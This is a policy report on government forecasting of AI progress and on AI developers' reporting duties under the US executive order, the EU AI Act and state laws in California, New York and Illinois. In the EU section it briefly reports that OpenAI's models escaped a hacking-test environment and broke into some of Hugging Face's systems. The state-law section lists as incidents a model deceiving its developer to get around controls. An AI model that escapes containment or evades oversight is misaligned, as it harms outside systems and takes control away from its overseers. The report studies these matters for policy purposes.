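The Government Office for Science ran a scenario exercise on AI in 2023. It consulted experts and chose five uncertainties: how capable AI systems become, who controls them, how safe they are, how widely people use them and how well countries cooperate. It combined different outcomes for these into five scenarios set in 2030. In one, AI disrupts the workforce, and in another it disappoints. Officials can take a policy, such as a compute threshold, and ask how it would work in each scenario. A threshold might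 be effective if a few large companies train all the dangerous models but useless if anyone can download one.

Three years later, the scenario in which AI disappoints looks much less plausible. The office gave no probabilities, so this doesn't make the exercise wrong, but it also means the office can't learn much from the outcome about how good its judgement was.

Some scenarios are closer to forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict events accurately. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded it and started again. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. But their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A minister who took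 the title as an expected date would have overestimated their confidence.

Indicators require less foresight. A government might decide, for example, to review its cyber defences once a model can complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Somebody has to keep measuring what models can do, and the threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the review.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government launched an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve intelligence analysis. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies give probabilities for events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a certain date, and the tournament ranks them by accuracy. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts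 in the first year, though only about 200 took part each month. Forecasters could use only public information, so the tournament tests officials' judgement but not whether secret information would improve their forecasts.

By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters. Its results are not public, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, and the available evidence of its value is anecdotal. In one example, from a copy of The Economist's report in the forum thread *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, answers to a question about Mozambique suggested a higher risk of jihadist activity than analysts had thought. The answers prompted others to look more closely and later proved right.

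INFER, the nearest American equivalent, grew out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and had a site open to the public. Russell (2022) wrote in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that INFER's purpose was to give early warning about science and technology. A University of Maryland laboratory affiliated with the Defense Department ran it with a software company, Cultivate Labs, until the think tank RAND took over in 2024. But its seed funding came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative acknowledges. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch AI's main donor.

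INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) sets out the method. Participants enter a probability and a short explanation, then update both as news comes in. The platform began by averaging everyone's forecasts and planned to give more weight later to people with good records. Once the outcome is known, it calculates a Brier score, which in its simplest form is

score = (p − x)^2

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes produce the highest scores.

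INFER, which became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has now closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that a selected group of 50 forecasters consistently beat the wider crowd that year. This shows that some participants were better than others, but not that the crowd's forecasts were good enough to act on.

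The rankings for AI questions are even less informative. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard, seven of the top ten people had answered only one question, so one good guess could have put each of them there.

In 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar put the same questions, some of them about AI, to both crowds, as INFER (2023) announced. The answers could have provided a stronger test of whether officials forecast AI better or worse than the public. However, INFER's results page for these questions ranks individuals and doesn't compare the two crowds.

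### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

The best evidence that government staff can forecast well comes from a prediction market that US intelligence agencies opened on their classified network in 2010. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the price implies about a 60% chance of the event. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

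Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on a prediction market, and that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one interviewee estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total before its funding ran out in 2020.

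The Good Judgment Project, which won a parallel research competition that ran from 2010 to 2015, produced even more accurate forecasts than the intelligence agencies' own market. It trained its forecasters, put them into groups and gave extra weight to the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters. It also made the combined forecasts more extreme, reasoning that each person had only part of the information. Arc Digital gives the example of an average of 80% becoming 95%. However, none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the project's forecasts in finished intelligence reports.

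Of those 25 national security professionals, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics as an obstacle. Analysts who had built careers on expertise had little reason to promote a tool that treated everyone's opinion alike. Answers could fall into more than one category, and 56% pointed to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, 48% to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were, and only 8% to difficulty of use. The interviewees all knew the projects and may have been unusually favourable to them, but that doesn't obviously distort their account of why colleagues weren't interested.

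The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior US officials, took it over and then handed it back to the research agency that had developed it. That agency decided that running a permanent service was not its job. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the intelligence agencies resume crowd forecasting. It suggests the RAND Forecasting Initiative as a possible host for a pilot, but that programme has since closed too.

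| Platform | Participants | Forecasts | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence prediction market, 2010–2020 | 4,300 intelligence staff | 190,000 | Better than traditional intelligence reports |
| Cosmic Bazaar, from 2020 | 2,000 by early 2023, mainly officials | Over 10,000 in the first year | None |
| INFER and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed | 3,433, including members of the public | 200,901 | Rankings of individuals |

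### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own body for studying new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Its board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Congressional committees requested most studies. Once the board approved a study, staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and affected groups, gathered evidence, sent drafts out for review and published a report. The reports explained how a technology might develop and set out options for Congress, generally without recommending one. The office produced roughly 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

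Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and the office was an early target, though it cost only about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports arrived too late to influence legislation and that Congress could get similar advice elsewhere. Some Republicans also thought it favoured Democrats, partly because it had been sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Congress ended its funding in 1995 but never repealed the law that had created it. The bill to establish the US safety institute in law would therefore give the institute limited protection, since Congress could still withhold its funding.

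Nothing fully replaced the office. Members of Congress relied on their research service, the National Academies and outside experts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

The complaint about slow reports would be more serious for AI. A thorough study could take two years, during which METR's time horizon would grow about elevenfold at its original pace. The office's methods would be better suited to slower-moving questions, such as how AI might change the electricity system, than to forecasting next year's models.

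### How outside forecasts have fared

Updating forecasts quickly would not have been enough to keep a government unit accurate, because outside forecasters who updated often also fell behind. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

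The table shows some of the misses. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were already higher than most people's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
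| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million award. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Forecasters did much better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

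These errors are not independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. One mistake about the trend could account for many of the errors in the table, so they are weaker evidence of poor judgement than the same number of unrelated errors would be. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

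Other reviews found forecasts to be more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40% for 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for AI research tasks were also about right. The main error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An official who relied on these forecasts would have underestimated AI progress in cybersecurity, which is more of a security concern than progress in mathematics.

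It is also unclear whether governments should prefer superforecasters to experts, or either group to simple trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed a large 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks and found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts. Both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. For a fast-moving quantity such as the time horizon, assuming no change would have been a very poor rule.

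### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project publishes regular revisions, so readers can see when and why its forecasts change. Its AI 2027 scenario has held up relatively well. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

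The group has since revised its forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence.

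Less than three months later, they were much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had previously given it an even chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

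METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is roughly what follows if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The group then extrapolated the recent rate of progress, which pointed to July or September 2027, and companies' self-reported productivity gains, which pointed to mid-2028. Its main model, limited to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027.

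The revision shows that the August forecast was a poor guide to November, but the new forecast could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case AI's contribution would be only 1.24 by the same calculation. Several of the methods also depend on evidence from a single company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. They also argue for pausing or slowing frontier development, and short timelines strengthen that case.

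### Would a government unit have done better?

No published evidence settles whether governments can forecast AI progress as well as outside groups. Comparing them would require scored government forecasts of AI over the same period, which neither Cosmic Bazaar nor INFER provides. The American prediction market shows that crowds of officials can beat conventional intelligence reports, but its questions were geopolitical and it ran in an earlier decade.

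The strongest reason to think a government could do better is that it could get access to information inside AI companies. Company leaders came closest in Todd's comparison, and they see new models before anyone else. If that is why they did well, a government unit that could inspect developers' records might do well too. METR's visit to Anthropic also supports this idea, since what METR learned there changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than any other evidence did. But company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and they may simply have been optimists at a time when optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate. In that case, having the same information would not make a government's forecasts as accurate as theirs.

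A government could also get forecasts from AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that leading models were probably level with the best human forecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison used a frozen set of human forecasts and left out the discussion and updating that make superforecasters accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Matching superforecasters would be a modest achievement in forecasting AI progress, where they fell far behind.

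Governments could cheaply test whether seeing developers' confidential records improves forecasts. They could put the same AI questions to officials with access to those records, officials without it and outside forecasters, then publish each group's scores. Perry World House (2022), a University of Pennsylvania research centre, already lists who may take part and what data they see among the basic design choices for government forecasting platforms. If the officials with access did no better than the others, a government could buy forecasts from outside groups and fund measurement of AI progress instead of its own forecasting.

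## What must developers report to governments?

If confidential records improve forecasts, a government needs a legal way to get them. The US federal government had one for about a year. The European Union and three American states now have reporting laws, but these mostly collect information about accidents and safety procedures. Only the EU's law lets officials demand a figure for training compute, and none requires developers to report what a model cost to train.

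### The US executive order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, very large AI models, and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The department therefore had to explain what AI models had to do with defence. It argued in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government should know who was developing such models, how reliable the models were and how well companies protected them from theft.

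The department sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would have to notify the department if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast connections between its machines (over 300 gigabits per second).

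The department would then ask the company about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights (the internal values set in training) and the model's results in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer and another seven for any follow-up questions. A company that no longer met either condition would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

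The two thresholds fitted together well. With the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format, the cluster threshold works out at

10^20 / (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about 33 days to reach 10^26 operations. Officials would normally have heard about the cluster well before anyone could finish a reportable training run on it. But the proposal did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit format, so the cluster threshold could also mean about 50,000 chips.

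The quarterly rule would have given the government a count of large training runs that companies were planning but had not started, which no outside group has. The department still relied on outside research when writing the rule. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and it cited an Epoch AI article for its statement that virtually no model in use was that large.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. An executive order can start reporting within months, but the next president can revoke the order in a day.

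### The EU's AI Act

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing 10^25 FLOP. This gives the Commission one report per model, which may not include the final FLOP total.

The technical documentation that developers must keep is more useful for tracking trends. Under Annex XI of the Act, it includes the number of parameters, the compute used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, developers must add their evaluation methods and results. Developers must also keep documentation for general-purpose models below the threshold, except for some open-source ones, so the AI Office could learn the training compute of many models for which Epoch AI has only estimates. But developers hand over the documentation only when the office asks, and the Act does not require the office to compile statistics from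 it.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the environment where it was testing their hacking skills and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", so OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence that the Act would force a less willing company to report.

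The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, New York and Illinois

California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced much of the text with California's. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require independent audits.

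All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, with New York's amending bill as the New York State Assembly (2026) introduced it and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

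| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the agency accepts |
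| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year from 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In all three states, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

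The state penalties are small for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September 2026, or $3 million about every 24 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of that revenue would be almost $2 billion. The main state penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that had trained a model above the threshold but earned little would have to report incidents but wouldn't face these penalties for failing to do so.

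The legal definition of an incident is narrow. In all three states a "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

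OpenAI's July incident would probably not have met any of the first three conditions, and it could have met the fourth only if the models had deceived OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI mentions recent assessments that state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Near misses are more common than disasters, which makes them more useful for spotting a trend, but the states could go years without receiving a report of one.

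### Incidents and procedures instead of trends

Little of the reporting required by California's law, for example, concerns the pace of AI progress. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, from cybersecurity to internal governance. With each new frontier model, it must publish seven basic facts, such as the supported languages and intended uses, and four summaries about risk assessment. An incident report has four parts. Of these 25 items, only the release date and the risk assessment results would help anyone measure how fast AI is advancing. The law doesn't require developers to disclose a compute figure, so readers can conclude only that a model reported as a frontier model used more than 10^26 operations.

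The next table shows what each regime yields.

| Regime | Compute | Cost | Capability | Internal use of AI | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed rule, 2023–2025 | Yes, for large clusters and planned runs | No | Safety test results | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on request | No, but energy use | Evaluation results, on request | Not specifically | Yes |
| California | Only that a model exceeds 10^26 | No | Summaries of risk assessments | Risks only | Yes |
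| New York, from 2027 | Only that a model exceeds 10^26 | No | Summaries of risk assessments | Risks only | Yes |
| Illinois | Only that a model exceeds 10^26 | No | Summaries that software can read | Risks only | Yes |
| US voluntary agreements | Not required | Not required | Tests by the US safety institute | Not required | Not required |

The reports that states require on internal use cover dangers, such as whether a model could get around oversight inside the company. A developer could comply fully without disclosing how much of its research AI does or how much that speeds up the work. Yet in November, evidence on these two points changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence did.

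New York came close to collecting data on cost. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original act covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in compute, so developers would have had to calculate their compute costs. The March amendments dropped that test, but the amending bill lets the new office add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. New York could ask for compute or cost figures without passing another law, provided it could show that they served those aims.

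California's SB 53 makes companies disclose how they manage risks, and public bodies then check their claims. The reporting was meant to give later laws better evidence, not to produce statistics. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the "evidence dilemma" that SB 53 is supposed to ease: a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

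Singer and colleagues consider the law a critical but insufficient first step. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, to build up the organisations that can test models, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Much depends on decisions the state has yet to make, including how detailed the safety frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency.

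One of the study's authors has joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and two now work at Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor. An adviser to the study is now at OpenAI. The study discloses all of these moves, which came after the work. The field is so small that a government seeking advice on reporting rules would struggle to find experts without ties to either the companies or the main funder of outside monitoring.

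California will soon need trend data. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. To judge whether 10^26 operations still marks the frontier, the department has to know how much compute the leading models use. SB 53 does not give it that information, so the department will most likely get it from Epoch AI.

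### What the US federal government gets voluntarily

Federal officials now depend mainly on companies to cooperate, including through voluntary agreements with the US safety institute. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, according to Coin Insider, but it left testing voluntary. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported a week later that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to require tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research.

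A voluntary agreement can give officials more than a law would. For example, a company might let testers use an unreleased model, which none of the three state laws requires. But the government can't build a reliable data series from such agreements, because a company that stops cooperating leaves a gap, probably just when its figures are becoming sensitive.

### Proposals made in 2026

Several of this year's proposals address the lack of evidence on AI research. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A federal task force under Jay Clayton was then working out the government's relationship with developers.

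A disclosure duty of this kind would need precise definitions. Otherwise, one company might report the share of its code that AI writes while another reports the hours its staff saved, and neither number would measure how much faster research was going. The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish a breakdown of their compute use. This would be easier to define and compare, since companies already have to allocate their chips, but publishing it would be voluntary.

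On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

The waiting period would require data that no American regulator collects. To decide what counts as "much stronger", officials would need a measure such as pretraining loss or the Epoch Capabilities Index. They would also need to know when a company started using the model internally. Evaluators inside the company could check both. If the law relied on the developer's own measure, the developer could influence whether the rule applied to it.

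Anthropic previously favoured lighter rules. In another essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The company backed transparency instead. But in June 2026 it proposed mandatory independent testing and a government power to block releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover models above 10^25 FLOP from developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. It would also require companies to calculate their research and development spending, which none of the existing laws does.

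It is uncertain whether Congress will adopt any of this. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a poor reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses in January, could pass a bill but may face resistance from the White House.

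Members of Congress have their own plans, most of which again focus on danger:

- A House bill introduced on 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported in September.
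- The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- A bipartisan House draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but bar states from enforcing laws aimed at AI development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

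The bipartisan draft could reduce the information governments receive. If Congress suspended the state laws, New York would lose its power to add reporting duties just as that power took effect. To make up for the loss, the federal replacement would have to require developers to report compute or cost.

### Would the figures be accurate?

A developer knows its own training compute far better than an outsider does, because it can add up its chip-hours or count operations directly.

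Accurate compute figures can be inconsistent because developers may follow different counting rules. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. The state laws refer to the original training run and later modifications, without mentioning synthetic data, so one model could have two correct totals. Totals also depend on how operations are counted. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal and Epoch AI's formula both count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would report half as much.

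Companies may also have reasons to report selectively. A developer near a threshold could save money by using the narrowest reasonable definition, while one that wanted to impress investors might use a broader one. The incentive to distort a figure is strongest when it triggers expensive duties, and would be weaker if governments collected it only for statistics.

Asking for several related quantities makes errors easier to find. The AI Office can ask for both compute and energy use, so it can compare them:

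compute ≈ (energy / power per chip) × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 gigawatt-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that much electricity would run the chips for about 71 million hours. At 35% utilisation, they would perform about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the reported number. The two reported figures would match only if the chips had averaged about 20% of their peak speed, well below the usual 30–50%. Failed runs or less efficient chips could explain the gap, and the office would know to ask about them. Officials could also use other agencies' records of chips and power.

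The American states have fewer ways to check what developers report. Their laws ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a wrong compute figure may not count as one. California's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs and knows that a reported total is wrong might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

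The auditors in Illinois will have more access, because they can see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety and transparency requirements. Those requirements don't include reporting compute or cost, so the audits won't verify such figures.

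Whatever the law requires, governments need staff to check what developers submit. In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal that would make developers submit models to the US safety institute for evaluation before release. The safety institute could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the safety institute's capacity to keep up with new models. Requirements to submit written reports likewise depend on officials having time to read them.

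### Why compute thresholds age

The Biden administration set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had used that much computation. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that the threshold was intended for a handful of systems but would cover more than 200 by 2030 under Epoch AI's median projection.

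The threshold also misses more models as time passes, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on many of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered models made this way, but the March amendments removed them. The laws also count only the compute used in training, so they can miss models that do much of their computing while answering.

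It may seem that regulators just need to update the number regularly. But which way they should move it depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the compute that leading developers use, which has grown about fivefold a year. If the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The lowest of the estimates that Barnett cites is a factor of 3 a year. Starting from 10^26, the right threshold after two years would be

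10^26 × 5^2 = 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP to follow the frontier

10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to follow a fixed capability

The two results differ by a factor of 225. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long. If a legislature doesn't say which purpose it wants the threshold to serve, officials have no basis for changing the number.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the US safety institute develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. This would match the purpose of the laws more closely, but a developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training, whereas it can estimate compute in advance. Under California's law, the Department of Technology is to prefer definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered and that outsiders can verify. Compute is better for giving developers early notice, but it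 is better for outside verification only when developers disclose it.

The EU combines the two approaches, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also change the threshold, for example because training has become more efficient, while California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature. A low threshold also helps with monitoring, because it produces data on more models. A government could set one threshold for reporting a few numbers and a much higher one for safety duties.

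### How heavy is the burden?

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation similarly complains that thresholds that cover too many models burden developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk.

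The cost of reporting figures appears to be small. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. At an illustrative $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000 a year. The department had reasons to keep its estimate low, but even ten times that amount would be 0.13% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold.

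Safety frameworks, risk assessments and audits make up most of what the states require, and they cost much more than a short statistical report on compute, training time, energy use and cost. Objections to the burden of reporting are therefore stronger against the existing laws than against such a report.

Duplication is also a fair complaint, since a developer might have to report one incident to three states and the EU, with different forms and deadlines. The states have tried to limit this by letting companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, but Congress hasn't passed one yet. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits.

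New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the states' systems. The fees add to the developers' burden, but they are likely to be small for such companies. They also give the regulators a source of money that does not depend on the yearly budget, which the US safety institute lacks.

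## Does the public learn anything from what developers report in confidence?

Most of what developers report to governments stays with the officials who receive it. The public may benefit if those officials make better decisions, but it learns something only if they also publish totals, counts or summaries. Secrecy laws generally allow some of this. The small number of companies training frontier models is a harder problem, because a published total can reveal one company's figure.

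### Four secrecy rules

The table compares four laws. It draws on *Article 78* from artificialintelligenceact.eu for the EU AI Act, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* from govinfo for the Defense Production Act, and CounselStack's text of California's SB 53. The fourth law, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA), covers many US government surveys, and the table relies on how the U.S. Energy Information Administration applies it.

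| Law | What it protects | Who else in government may see it | What officials may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code | Anyone involved in applying the Act, under the same duty of secrecy | A list of systemic-risk models, without trade secrets |
| Defense Production Act | Anything that the company asks to keep confidential, or that the president considers confidential | Not specified | Nothing protected, unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence |
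| California's SB 53 | Reports on incidents, on risks from internal use, and from whistleblowers | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and relevant state agencies, but not for reports on internal use | Yearly anonymised totals of incidents, from 2027 |
| CIPSEA | Survey answers that an agency has promised to keep confidential | Others doing statistical work | Totals that don't reveal a respondent |

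The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to survey AI developers, gives companies the most control, because their information stays confidential if they ask. The president can override the request only in the interest of national defence, so the public's interest in knowing how fast AI is advancing would not be grounds for release. An official who wilfully breaks the rule faces up to a year in prison. The clause doesn't mention sharing with other agencies. Between 1953 and 1992 the Act expressly barred most of the government from seeing one price-control agency's data, so the lack of a similar ban today suggests that agencies are allowed to share.

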